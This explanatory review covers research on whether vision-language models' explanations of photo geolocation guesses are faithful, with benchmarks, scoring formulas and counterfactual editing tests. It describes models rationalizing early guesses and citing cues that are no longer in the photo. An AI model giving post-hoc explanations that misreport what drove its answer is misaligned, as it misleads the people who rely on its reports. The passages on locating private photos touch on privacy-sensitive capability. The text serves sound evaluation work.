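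The champions also differ in what they cite. When the researchers compared two experts' chains for the same scene, the average agreement was about 57 out of 100, whereas a paraphrase of a single chain scored about 98 against the original. These differences don't show that any chain is unfaithful, because a street scene usually contains more evidence than a champion needs. Two players can identify Argentina from different cues and both report those cues correctly. But the extra evidence also means that a player who recognized Argentina at a glance could easily find plausible reasons afterwards.

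Psychologists have studied how well people report the causes of their judgments, though not with GeoGuessr players. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgment often have no access to its cause and name a plausible one instead. Their explanation is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

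In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then handed them a photo and asked for their reasons. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed about a quarter of these swaps at most. When they missed a swap, they justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing a detail that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. So people can give a specific, fluent reason that refers to something in the picture but had nothing to do with their choice.

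It is unclear how much of this applies to GeoGuessr. The swap probably wouldn't work on a champion who has just guessed Argentina and is told the guess was Uruguay. Location has a right answer, and players learn much of what they know in words. Zhang and colleagues drew 6,227 pairs of images and clues from just two players' guides, including the tip that British chevrons are black with white arrows. A player who has memorized such a rule and then cites it may well have used it. Players also probably report their slow steps correctly, because they are aware of comparing the angle of a ridge with a map. Their explanations are most doubtful for the first guess of a country, which a practised player may make without any steps.

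When experts explain their guesses probably matters too. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people are more reliable when they say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain the causes later. By that standard, the best human evidence would be the YouTubers' raw commentary, spoken before the game revealed the answer, but NaviClues replaces it with GPT-4o's retelling.

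A better test would be to edit the concrete pole out of the Argentine scene and see whether the expert still says Argentina. None of these datasets includes such a test. It is awkward to run with people because an expert who has seen the original will remember it. The test would need other champions of equal skill who had never seen the scene, and many scenes to average out their differences. A model can look at the altered photo with no memory of the original, so its explanations are easier to test in this way than a champion's.

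## How closely do models' explanations match the experts'?

GeoRC scores a model's explanation by how much it has in common with a champion's reasoning chain for the same scene. The judge compares only the two texts, without the photo, and guessing the right country does not raise a model's score.

### How GeoRC scores an explanation

Talreja and colleagues have each model write its explanation as a list, one point to a line. The judge is a small text-only model from the Qwen 3 family. It reads one of these points together with the champion's whole chain and gives a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the point matches anything the champion wrote. The average over all the model's points is the precision. The judge then compares each of the champion's points with the model's whole explanation, and the average of those scores is the recall. The F1 score combines the two:

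F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall. A model therefore gains little by naming only one safe cue, which gives high precision but low recall, or by listing everything in the picture, which gives high recall but low precision.

In an invented example, a model makes four points about a country road: traffic keeps left, the soil is red, the sky is blue, and a house has a tin roof. The champion makes five: traffic keeps left, the soil is dark red and sandy, and three more about the utility poles, the road's edge and the crops. The judge gives the model's points 100, 60, 0 and 0, which average to a precision of 40. It gives the champion's points 100, 50, 0, 0 and 0, which average to a recall of 30. F1 is then 2 × 40 × 30 / 70, or about 34. The tin roof lowers the score because the champion didn't mention it, even though it may well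 be there.

The judge must score a point 0 unless both texts use the same type of evidence, and a true statement about the right country earns nothing by itself. Human graders are told to judge the features and ignore the geography attached to them, so "White outer lines typical of Africa" and "White outer lines typical of the Middle East" count as agreeing. Under the human graders' guidelines, a model can match the champion on a cue while drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

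The judge's scores are typically off by about 12 points, some too high and others too low. Across the 225 pairs of texts that the champions also graded, its average score was within about a point of theirs, so averages over hundreds of explanations are more reliable than individual scores.

### Better guesses without closer agreement

The table gives the results, with the share of scenes for which each writer named the right country.

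| Who wrote the explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions, compared with one another | 55.06 | 65.41 | 56.69 | 90.0–97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.19 | 47.58 | 43.74 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.59 | 44.10 | 43.42 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.15 | 44.30 | 42.76 | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 | 49.68 | 42.14 | 42.31 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.17 | 38.17 | 40.19 | 90.4% |
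| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.95 | 48.26 | 29.09 | 69.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.55 | 35.55 | 25.23 | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.26 | 36.86 | 24.00 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 26.78 | 25.15 | 22.41 | 64.4% |
| A language model told the place but not shown the photo | 27.91 | 20.12 | 18.13 | – |
| A champion's chain for a different place | 2.75 | 2.52 | 1.90 | – |

(The F1 figures are lower than the formula gives for the averages beside them, presumably because the researchers computed F1 for each explanation and then averaged.)

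Champions score only about 57 when compared with one another, so a model can hardly be expected to reach 100. A language model given only the name of the place scores 18. GPT-4.1 gets about two thirds of the way from 18 to 57, Gemini 3 Pro a little over half, and the small open models between a tenth and three tenths.

The blind lists had higher precision than any of the four small models, even though those models were given the photo. This comparison is a little unfair, because the writer of the blind lists knew the place and the small models often guessed the wrong country. Qwen2.5-VL had the same recall as GPT-4.1 but about half the precision, which Talreja and colleagues attribute to its many irrelevant points.

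Commercial models that are better at locating photos don't tend to give explanations closer to a champion's. Gemini 3 Pro names the right country far more often than GPT-4.1, but its F1 is 3.5 points lower, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap (38.8 to 41.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 42.3 to 45.1 for GPT-4.1). GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is less certain because its interval overlaps with theirs. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so training models to reason at length did not obviously bring their explanations closer to an expert's.

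Gemini 3 Pro's low score comes entirely from low recall. Its precision is the highest of any model's and close to the champions' own. Most of the cues it cites are ones a champion would cite, but it leaves out more of the champion's list. F1 is the same whether the model didn't notice the omitted cues, used them without saying so, or didn't need them.

The comparison with the champions has some weaknesses. Their 57 covers only the 150 scenes they had in common, whereas the models' scores cover all 500. Every model also got the same short prompt, with no tuning for individual models. The prompt lists examples of the evidence to give, "such as lane markings, vegetation type, soil type, traffic bollards, visible language, architectural tendencies", so even a model that recognized the country at a glance would have been prompted for such details.

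Talreja and colleagues did not test o3. The newest model in their table is Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. The nearest equivalent for o3 is a score from a different benchmark.

### EarthWhere's thinking score

Qian and colleagues ran o3 on the EarthWhere benchmark, whose street-level photos come with short lists of clues taken from geolocation videos. Their thinking score measures how many of these clues a model's reasoning uses. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges, one clue at a time, whether the reasoning text relies on the clue to narrow the candidate locations or support the conclusion. A clue that the model mentions in passing, dismisses or misreads doesn't count, and Gemini must answer no when a case is unclear. In the plain version of the score, using two clues out of three earns 0.67.

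Some clues are worth more than others, so the researchers also weight them by their Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. Here the members are the clues and the winnings are the quality of the answer. Let v(S) be the quality of the answer that one could expect from a set of clues S alone. The contribution of clue i is the rise in v when it joins the set, and this depends on which clues were there already. The Shapley value averages the rise over every order in which the clues could arrive. With K clues in all, the weight of clue i is

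w(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out clue i, and |S| is the number of clues in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the clues in S come before i. The thinking score is the sum of the weights of the clues that the model used.

For example, suppose a photo has two clues, a street sign and a style of fence. Answer quality is 0 with neither clue, 0.6 with only the sign, 0.2 with only the fence, and 1 with both. The sign adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second (from 0.2 to 1), so its weight is the average, 0.7. The fence adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its weight is 0.3. A model that uses only the fence therefore scores 0.3, compared with 0.5 under the plain version.

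The scores below are for models without web search, with o3 and GPT-5 at their high reasoning setting. The researchers report separate scores for photos where the answer must be coordinates and photos where it must be a place name. The YouTube photos are mostly of Europe and America, and those from the video site Bilibili are mostly of China.

| Thinking score | YouTube, coordinates | YouTube, place names | Bilibili, coordinates | Bilibili, place names |
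|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.814 | 0.762 | 0.436 | 0.520 |
| o3 | 0.686 | 0.646 | 0.425 | 0.481 |
| GPT-5 | 0.521 | 0.499 | 0.249 | 0.375 |

By this measure, o3 uses about two thirds of the weighted clues on the YouTube photos and fewer than half on the Bilibili ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is hard to interpret because it is both the judge and the source of the clues.

GPT-5's thinking scores depend on what OpenAI discloses as well as on how the model reasons. With web search on, GPT-5 placed 64 per cent of the YouTube coordinate photos within a kilometre, against 55 per cent for o3, but its thinking score was 0.354, against 0.789 for o3. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 had supplied high-level summaries in place of its full reasoning. OpenAI withholds o3's full reasoning too, so o3's thinking scores may also be too low, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

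### Does using the right clues go with right answers?

Thinking scores are only weakly linked to answer quality. Across photos, the correlation between the weighted thinking score and answer quality was 0.221 for o3 and 0.133 for GPT-5. Squaring these figures shows that about 5 per cent of the variation in answer quality goes with variation in the thinking score for o3, and about 2 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-4o had the strongest correlation, at 0.389. One reason Qian and colleagues give for the weak link is that models often pick up several clues correctly but miss the decisive one.

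The researchers treat a higher correlation as a sign of more faithful reasoning. They justify using Shapley weights on the grounds that these raised the correlation in 13 of 16 set-ups, by about 0.03 on average. But a model that only listed features typical of its guess would also show a high correlation, because it would name the right clues when its guess was right and the wrong ones when it was wrong. A faithful model could show a low correlation if one clue was enough to locate most photos and the others on the list made no difference. The photo's difficulty also affects both scores in the correlation, since a clear street sign makes the clues easier to name and the street easier to find.

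The weights don't measure what affected a model's guess either. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated a Shapley value for each clue from a text prompt containing the clues, the correct answer and a written line of reasoning. Nobody masked clues in the photos and reran the models to see how their guesses changed. For a photo with three clues, measuring the values would require running each model on eight versions of the photo, one for each combination of clues, and the weights would differ from model to model. Gemini's estimates are better read as opinions about how strongly each clue indicates the location, and they are probably reasonable.

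Qian and colleagues gave some models one, two or three of the clues in words along with the photo, and the answers generally improved. So the clues are useful to a model that is told about them, but this doesn't show whether the model would have noticed them or relied on them without help.

### Which cited cues go with smaller errors?

Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked at which cited cues accompany good guesses, without comparing them with experts' cues. Their paper, *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, used 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries. They asked models to describe their reasoning before guessing, and had another model tag each description with any of 12 categories, such as vegetation, signage, or lighting and shadows. They then compared the average error for each category with the model's overall average error.

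Guesses that cited signage or language had the smallest errors, both for the models and for eight volunteers with little or no experience of GeoGuessr. Vegetation was a common cue, but guesses that cited it were poor, though GPT-4o did better with it than the volunteers or Claude 3 Opus did. For most categories of cue, the error was close to the model's overall average, so knowing which kind of cue a model cited is little help in judging how far to trust its guess. These models are old (the best was OpenAI's o1), and newer ones could differ.

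Models' guesses may be more accurate when they cite signs because photos with legible signs are easier to locate. A model that describes such a photo will usually mention the sign, even if it worked out the country from something else. Likewise, models may cite vegetation mainly when a photo shows an empty road with no better clues, which would explain the large error. Jay and colleagues warn that stated reasoning is not always faithful and may leave out elements the model used.

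They also found that the volunteers' errors and GPT-4o's were only weakly correlated, at 0.196. The volunteers and GPT-4o mostly misplaced different photos, although both did best with the same kinds of cue. This could be because GPT-4o relies on features that the volunteers didn't use, but it could equally be because it has more information about, say, Chilean road signs than eight beginners do.

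### Raising the score

Developers can make a model's explanations more like the experts'. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* describes GeoSkill, a system that does this without retraining the model. GPT-5.2 first reduced champions' reasoning chains to 1,080 short rules, called skills. According to one, Cyrillic signs and a dry steppe road are not enough to choose Kazakhstan over Kyrgyzstan. A model from the Qwen 3.5 family describes each new photo, retrieves seven relevant skills and reasons with them. Every major claim must rest on both a visible feature and a skill. Between rounds, GPT-5.2 reviews the failures and adds, merges or deletes skills.

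GeoSkill scored an F1 of 60.31 on GeoRC's scenes. The same model scored 56.88 without skills and 57.56 with randomly chosen ones, so the right skills added about three points. They improved the guesses more, raising the share within 25 km of the true location from 10.9 to 16.5 per cent.

These F1 scores can't be compared with the ones in GeoRC's own table. The model without skills already appears to match the champions as well as they match one another, which is hard to believe when GPT-5 scored only 42. GeoCLIP, an older system, gets 48.93 even though it outputs only coordinates, so the text scored against the champions' chains can't have been its own explanation.

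GeoSkill may also partly repeat the answers. Its skills come from champions' chains, and *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* doesn't describe keeping the scenes that supplied the skills separate from the test scenes. If a champion's remark about a fence in Oman became a skill, and the system retrieved it for the same scene, the agreement would show only that retrieval works.

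The paper's account of GeoSkill's failures shows how a system's explanations can agree with the champions' without being faithful. In one case, the system mistook a scene in Oman for the United Arab Emirates. According to the paper, it settled on the Emirates early, from features common to the whole Gulf, then tended to rationalize that guess instead of testing it against neighbouring countries. It did much the same in another case with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, despite having a skill for telling them apart. This is an interpretation of the system's written records, not a measurement. If it is right, a system can cite expert rules throughout just to justify a guess it has already made.

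*Recognition through Reasoning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead builds visual grounding into the training of its model, GLOBE. The researchers trained a small open VLM by reinforcement learning. The model produced several answers for each photo and learned to favour those that earned higher rewards. One of the rewards is the share of things named in the explanation that match a checklist. The checklist combines what an image-labelling program finds in the photo with what is mentioned in a reference explanation written by other VLMs. An explanation that names a road, some trees, a minibus and a temple would earn 0.75 if the program found the road and the trees, the reference mentioned the temple, and neither included the minibus. It would earn the same score even if the VLM that wrote the reference had made up the temple.

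Adding this reward raised GLOBE's accuracy from 51.68 to 53.16 per cent for cities and from 87.62 to 88.54 per cent for countries. Li and colleagues describe the resulting reasoning as more interpretable and visually grounded, and they give examples, but they report only accuracy for the experiment that isolates the reward. GLOBE might have improved because it writes down real features and then uses them, or the gain might be a side effect of training with an extra signal.

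GLOBE's training adds a reward for naming things on the checklist to a reward for naming the right place, but neither reward depends on whether the explanation is connected to the guess. A model could get both by recognizing the city from its general look and then mentioning the road and the trees. So neither GeoSkill nor GLOBE comes with evidence that its explanations are more faithful, although GeoSkill's are closer to what experts write and GLOBE's training favours things that are likely to be in the photo.

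### Why agreement is not faithfulness

Two models could place the same street in Senegal from a faint colour cast in Google's images that no player has ever noticed. A model that honestly cites the colour cast would score 0, because that cue isn't on the champion's list. The other model could score close to 100 with a false explanation that cites sandy soil, acacias and the shape of the kerb, since all three happen to be on the list.

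How often either happens is unknown. The blind lists show that reciting a country's typical features earns some points. There is less evidence that models use cues no expert lists. Gemini 3 Pro combines high accuracy with low recall, which could be because it relies on such cues or because it simply writes less.

A high score still shows that an explanation describes the particular photo, at least in part. A model can't raise its score from 18 to 44 using only the name of the country. To match a champion who cites distant snow poles or the back of a road sign, it usually has to have detected them in the photo. Those details may not have influenced the guess, though, because a model can examine a photo closely after choosing a location.

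Talreja and colleagues are inconsistent about what their scores measure. Their abstract calls many VLMs "startlingly bad at explaining which image evidence led to their prediction", which is a claim about faithfulness that comparisons with a champion's text cannot support. Their main argument, which is better, is that people need explanations they can check, because such explanations inspire trust and teach people to locate photos themselves. Champions pick cues that separate one country from another and describe them plainly, so an explanation that resembles theirs is likely to consist of points that a reader can verify and that bear on the answer.

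This is a reasonable case for using agreement as a rough measure of whether an explanation can be checked. The main objection is that a model might give different cues that are just as visible and diagnostic. Talreja and colleagues concede that two lists of true statements with nothing in common could lead to the same country, but think it unlikely. Such complete differences are probably rare, but even champions' lists normally differ in part, and partial differences lower a model's score.

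The argument also assumes that a reader who can check an explanation will catch more wrong guesses. A fairly easy test would be to show people without GeoGuessr experience right and wrong guesses, with explanations of varying F1, and see which wrong guesses they reject. Talreja and colleagues had only champions grade the explanations, and asked them how well the texts matched, not whether to believe the guess.

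## How can one test whether a cited cue drove the guess?

One can test a cited cue by editing it out of the photo, giving the model the edited photo in a new conversation, and comparing the two guesses. If a bollard led the model to guess Slovenia, removing only the bollard should change the guess or at least make it less certain. The conversation has to be new because the model may repeat its first answer if that answer is still in its context.

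Jay and colleagues found that guesses citing signs were more accurate, but photos with signs may simply have been easier to locate. Comparing a photo with an edited copy of itself also avoids this problem. Both copies show the same place, so how hard the place is to locate cannot explain a difference between the guesses.

### Taking the cited cues away, and showing nothing else

The usual measures come from research on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, wanted to evaluate models that classify a passage and pick out the words that supposedly justify the label. They proposed deleting those words in one test and keeping only those words in another. If x is the whole input, r the cited part and j the model's original answer, the measures are

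comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

where m( )ⱼ is the probability that the model gives to answer j. For a photo, r is the set of cited cues and j is the place guessed. Comprehensiveness then comes from a removal test, and sufficiency from a test that shows the model only the cited cues.

Suppose a model gives Brazil a probability of 0.80 and cites red soil, a utility pole and a shop sign (all the numbers are invented). Painting out the three cues lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.45. Painting out everything else instead lowers it to 0.70, so sufficiency is 0.10. Both results support the explanation. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means the cited cues are enough.

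A comprehensiveness score near zero means the model could reach its guess without the cited cues. A high sufficiency score suggests that the explanation omits something the model needed. Both measures also work for mistaken guesses, because j is whatever answer the model gave.

DeYoung and colleagues offer these measures as a starting point and call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. With photos, the sufficiency test is the less reliable of the two. Few images in a model's training data resemble a utility pole on a plain grey background, and the model may not recognize the pole without a road beside it. If the guess stays the same, the cited cues were probably enough, but if it changes, the unusual image may be the cause.

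### Measures for a model that only names a place

A closed model such as o3 usually returns a place name or coordinates without a probability for every country. One substitute is distance. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) compared o3's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's median distance errors, and the share of cities they got right, with and without the visible text in photos. With distance error, the two formulas become

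removal effect = error(x without r) − error(x)

cited-only effect = error(r alone) − error(x)

The median over many photos is safer than the mean, because a single guess on the wrong continent can dominate a mean.

But a change in error measures how much a cue helps accuracy, which is slightly different from whether it affected the guess. If removing a sign moves the guess from 300 km east of the right spot to 300 km west of it, the error is the same even though the sign made a difference. Removing a misleading cue may even reduce the error. It therefore helps to also record the distance between the old guess and the new one.

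The other substitute is the rate at which the guessed country changes:

switch rate = photos whose guessed country changes / all photos tested

In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used this measure for districts of Los Angeles. They tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and doesn't write explanations. A guess near a border can change country by moving a few kilometres, while a guess within Brazil can move 2,000 km and still count as unchanged. Reporting both the distance moved and the switch rate guards against both problems.

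A single unchanged guess is also a coarse result. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) points out that a model's answer can stay the same when its internal support for that answer has weakened substantially. Running the model many times on each version of the photo gives a finer measure. If it answers Brazil in 18 of 20 runs on the original photo and 11 of 20 on the edited one, the estimated comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35.

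### When one cue can stand in for another

Redundant cues are the main reason removal tests mislead. In another invented example, a photo of a Brazilian street shows a shop sign in Portuguese and a Brazilian type of utility pole. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the model's answer scores 0.7 with either cue alone, 0.8 with both and 0 with neither.

Removing either the sign or the pole lowers the quality by only 0.1, but removing both lowers it from 0.8 to 0, so testing the cues one at a time would understate their importance. Each cue's Shapley value is 0.4, the average of the 0.7 it contributes when added first and the 0.1 it contributes when added second. A small removal effect therefore does not prove that a citation is false.

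Street scenes probably contain many such substitute cues, since GeoRC's champions could reach the same country with rather different lists of cues. *GeoCloak* (2026), which describes a system for hiding a photo's location, gives an example from Columbus, Ohio. Removing the photo's main cue did not change the model's guess, apparently because the model used other cues instead.

Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) met a related difficulty in *VFaith*, where they replaced cues instead of erasing them. They tested closed models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on pictures edited so that a different answer became correct. One sample edit replaces Christ the Redeemer above Rio de Janeiro with the Statue of Liberty but leaves the bay and the city unchanged. A model that still answers "Rio" may have noticed the new statue and given more weight to the landscape. Yu and colleagues checked the edited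 pictures by hand, partly because changing only some of the relevant cues could make a question ambiguous. They collected the cues from several models' reasoning, so the benchmark does not test whether each model's own explanation is faithful.

When the cited cues are redundant, a test should remove them all together and then restore them one at a time. For six cues, testing every combination takes 64 versions of the photo. A smaller design uses 14: the original, one with no cited cues, six that each lack one cue and six that each keep only one. At 20 runs per version, that takes 280 queries, and it would reveal the redundancy in the Brazilian example. If the guess stays the same without any of the cited cues, something uncited was enough to support it, though the cited cues may still have contributed to the original guess.

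A Shapley value of 0.4 also doesn't show how much the pole contributed to the original guess. The model might weigh the sign and the pole together every time, or it might rely almost entirely on the sign and use the pole only when there is no sign to read. Both kinds of model could produce the same results on the edited photos, but for the second kind, an explanation of the original guess that treats the two cues as equally important would be misleading.

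### Is it the cue or the edit?

A guess can change after an edit for reasons unrelated to the cue. The simplest is chance, since reasoning models can answer differently each time they get the same photo. Suppose a model names Brazil in 80 per cent of runs. In two batches of ten runs on the identical photo, the share naming Brazil will typically differ by about 18 percentage points (one standard deviation). With 100 runs in each batch, the difference falls to about 6 points. Repeated runs on the unaltered photo are therefore needed to tell a cue's effect from this variation.

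Covering any part of a photo also destroys information and makes the picture look odd. Masking uncited regions of equal area shows how much of the change in the guess comes from these effects. DeYoung and colleagues used a similar baseline for text. On a task about pairs of sentences, they deleted the words with the highest attention weights, which some researchers treat as a sign of what a model relied on. This lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.105 on average, but deleting random words lowered it by 0.081, so most of the drop had little to do with which words they chose.

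Lee and colleagues paired each mask with a random one that had the same number of pixels, and *Evidence-RL* (2026) compares the region that holds the evidence with matched regions that do not. Besides being the same size, the control region should have about as much detail as the cited one, because a patch of empty sky contains much less than a shopfront of equal area. It should also lie in a similar part of the picture.

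The cue's own effect is then the change after removing it minus the change after the control edit. Mohammad and Younis (2026) make this subtraction in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* for yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures. To measure reliance on text, they paste in a sentence that denies an object is there and, as the control, one that confirms it is. Both edits add writing to the picture, but only the first is misleading. For the Brazilian street, one could replace the Portuguese shop sign with a Spanish one and, as the control, with a different Portuguese one.

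Comparing the removal of cited cues with the removal of random regions is an easy test, because random regions mostly contain nothing useful. A harder test is to remove cues that an expert would consider diagnostic but the model did not cite. If this changes the guess as often as removing cited cues does, readers learn nothing from a citation about whether the cue influenced the guess.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* reduces this comparison to a single correlation. The researchers removed one object from each of several thousand pictures and correlated the shift in the model's answer probabilities with whether its explanations mentioned the object. A correlation of zero would mean that mentioning an object had no linear relation to its influence on the answer. The average correlation across eight open models was between 0.13 and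 0.30, depending on the dataset and on whether the explanation came before or after the answer. The researchers also tried a simpler score that counts a failure only if the top answer changes and the explanations never mention the object. Every model scored above 0.85 on it, largely because the top answer seldom changed.

Finally, the edit should leave no visible trace. A black rectangle shows the model that something is hidden, and its outline may reveal what. An image editor that fills the gap has to make up the background behind the bollard and might add a new cue, such as a hedge typical of England. Bollards also tend to come in rows, so the editor must remove all of them, along with their shadows.

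One way to measure how much the editing itself affects the guess is to run the photo through the same editor with instructions to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests* did this for 500 photos and one model, Qwen3.5-9B. When the model reasoned before answering, its top answer changed in 13.8 per cent of cases after an object was removed, and in 8.0 per cent after the editor was told to change nothing. The removals had a real effect, but a study without this control would have overstated it considerably. Mohammad and Younis found that, in the two models they checked, such placebo edits moved answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. The effect of editing evidently varies with the model and the editor, so each study needs its own control.

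*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) also uses a program to check where each edit fell. The program outlines the target and accepts the edit if more than 10 per cent of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30 per cent of those outside it changed. This may be good enough for questions about a tennis racket, but it is too lax for photo location, because almost 30 per cent of the background could change, including the distant snow poles.

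### Light, soil and vegetation

Many of the cues that models cite are hard to mask because they have no outline. The reasons Jay and colleagues categorized included climate, vegetation, and lighting and shadows, which can indicate the hemisphere, the season or the time of day. Painting out the trees in a rural scene might cover half the picture, leaving little room for a mask of the same size elsewhere. A palm-shaped mask would also still be recognizable as a palm.

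Lee and colleagues masked vegetation and sky and filled the gaps. They did not mask roads and buildings because filling such large areas could alter the geometry of the scene, and they warn that differences in mask size limit comparisons between types of cue. Li and Liu (2026) edit evidence in pictures to test models' safety decisions in their benchmark, *EviSafe*. They likewise identify changes to the scene or context as the main group of edits prone to artefacts.

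Altering a diffuse cue is often better than removing it. An experimenter could turn the red soil in a Brazilian scene grey-brown while keeping its texture and shadows. As a control, they could shift the soil's colour by the same amount to another red found in Brazil. Making the change in several steps also helps. If the share of guesses for Brazil falls steadily as the red fades, an editing artefact is a less likely explanation, because every version was edited with the same tool.

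Such edits are still hard to do cleanly. Red dust also settles on kerbs, walls and tyres, so if only the road verge is turned grey, a model might detect the mismatch with a red-stained wall beside it. Mirroring a photo reverses the direction of the shadows, but it also reverses the writing and puts the traffic on the other side of the road.

Strong blurring can serve as a rough test of whether a photo's broad features are enough to locate it. It makes lettering illegible and erases thin poles, but it keeps colour and coarse texture. A model that still names the right country from a blurred copy doesn't need the fine details. But the test can't show whether the model used the soil, the vegetation or the general layout, so an explanation that credits the soil in particular remains unverified.

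### Does the model still cite a cue that has gone?

After removing a cited cue, a tester can check the model's new explanation as well as its new guess. Ding and colleagues do both. They ask a model a question about a picture, then ask for an explanation in the same conversation. A language model extracts the visual features that the explanation cites, an image editor alters up to two of them, and the tested model answers and explains again. In one example, a model identifies a racket and cites its strings. The editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, but the model gives the same answer and cites the strings again.

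The scoring allows for redundant cues. A model that recognizes a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still call it a car after the headlights disappear, and fails only if it still cites the headlights. Applied to a photo's location, the check has four possible outcomes.

| After removal | The model stops citing the cue | The model still cites the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The guess changes more than in the controls | Supports faithfulness | Mixed: the cue affected the guess, but the new explanation misdescribes the photo |
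| The guess stays the same | Undecided: the cue was redundant or never mattered | Supports post-hoc rationalization |

If the model makes the same guess after a cue is edited out of the photo, and still cites that cue, the citation cannot come from the edited photo. It probably comes from what the model associates with the place. The first explanation may have cited the cue for the same reason, in which case the cue's presence in the original photo was a coincidence. This evidence is only indirect, though, because the model could have detected the cue in the original photo and cited it from association only after the edit.

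The procedure works with closed models because it only requires a model to accept pictures and return text. Ding and colleagues tested one such model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 300 questions about everyday objects, driving scenes and spatial relations. After the first edit, its answers were consistent with the altered picture in 71 per cent of cases and its explanations in 61 per cent, close to the best result among the six models.

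A language model judged consistency, and the combined score fell from about 0.60 to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 replaced a Qwen model as the judge. Two people assessed 100 of the edits and agreed on 88, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on 83 of those 88. Ding and colleagues treat failures as evidence of unfaithfulness, but say that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency.

A model may also cite a missing cue because it misperceives the photo. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited an expected part out of the object in each of 118 pictures and asked models whether the part was visible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered no in 44.1 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 in 57.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 75.4 per cent. All three recognized the part in more than 93 per cent of the original pictures. If a model wrongly perceives a bollard that was edited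 out of a photo, that error could produce its guess. An explanation citing the bollard would then be faithful to how the model reached the guess but mistaken about what the photo shows.

To distinguish rationalization from misperception, one can ask the model in a fresh conversation whether the edited photo shows a bollard, without mentioning the photo's location. If the model answers no but cites the bollard whenever it explains its guess, rationalization is the better explanation. If it answers yes, misperception remains possible. Misperception may be less common with bollards than in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, who chose parts that an object normally has, whereas many roads have no bollards. One could also measure how often the model cites bollards for Slovenian roads that never had any. A high rate would suggest that it cites them because it associates them with the country's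 name.

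## What happens to the guess when cues are removed, replaced or added?

Several research groups have edited cues in photos and asked models to locate the edited versions. Most were studying privacy, so they tested whether an edit made the guess less accurate and rarely re-examined the model's explanation. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of which cues a model relies on than of whether it reports them faithfully.

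### Hiding a cue from o3

In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced DoxBench, a set of 500 photos they took in California with their own phones. They also gave o3 photos from other places, some with one cue covered by a digital overlay.

One such photo, from Suzhou in eastern China, shows a stainless-steel cross. o3 correctly named Dushu Lake Christian Church. With the cross covered, it could name only the city, citing the wide stretch of water and the skyline. In a photo from Cleveland, Ohio, o3 still gave the right position after the key clue was covered, but this time it cited the waterfront and the railway tracks.

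Luo and colleagues think that o3 fell back on other evidence in Cleveland. That is plausible, but the hidden clue may have contributed little to its original guess. These are also individual cases. The researchers write that they saw results like the Suzhou one several times, but they don't report how many photos they tried or how often the guess changed. They also mention no control in which they covered another part of the photo. They used o3 in ChatGPT, where it can search the web, so covering the cross may have changed what it looked up as well as what it saw. They print o3's answers to both versions of each photo but don't measure how its cited cues changed.

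They do give figures for blurring. They blurred location-relevant clues by hand and compared three models' guesses before and after.

| | Median error | Within 564 m | Gave a usable address |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, original photos | 0.24 km | 47.4% | 94.7% |
| o3, clues blurred | 5.72 km | 6.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1, original photos | 1.34 km | 15.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1, clues blurred | 3.74 km | 0% | 70.0% |
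| Gemini 2.5 Pro, original photos | 1.03 km | 50.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, clues blurred | 1.62 km | 25.0% | 100% |

(The 564 metres come from California's privacy law, which counts a location as "precise" within that radius.)

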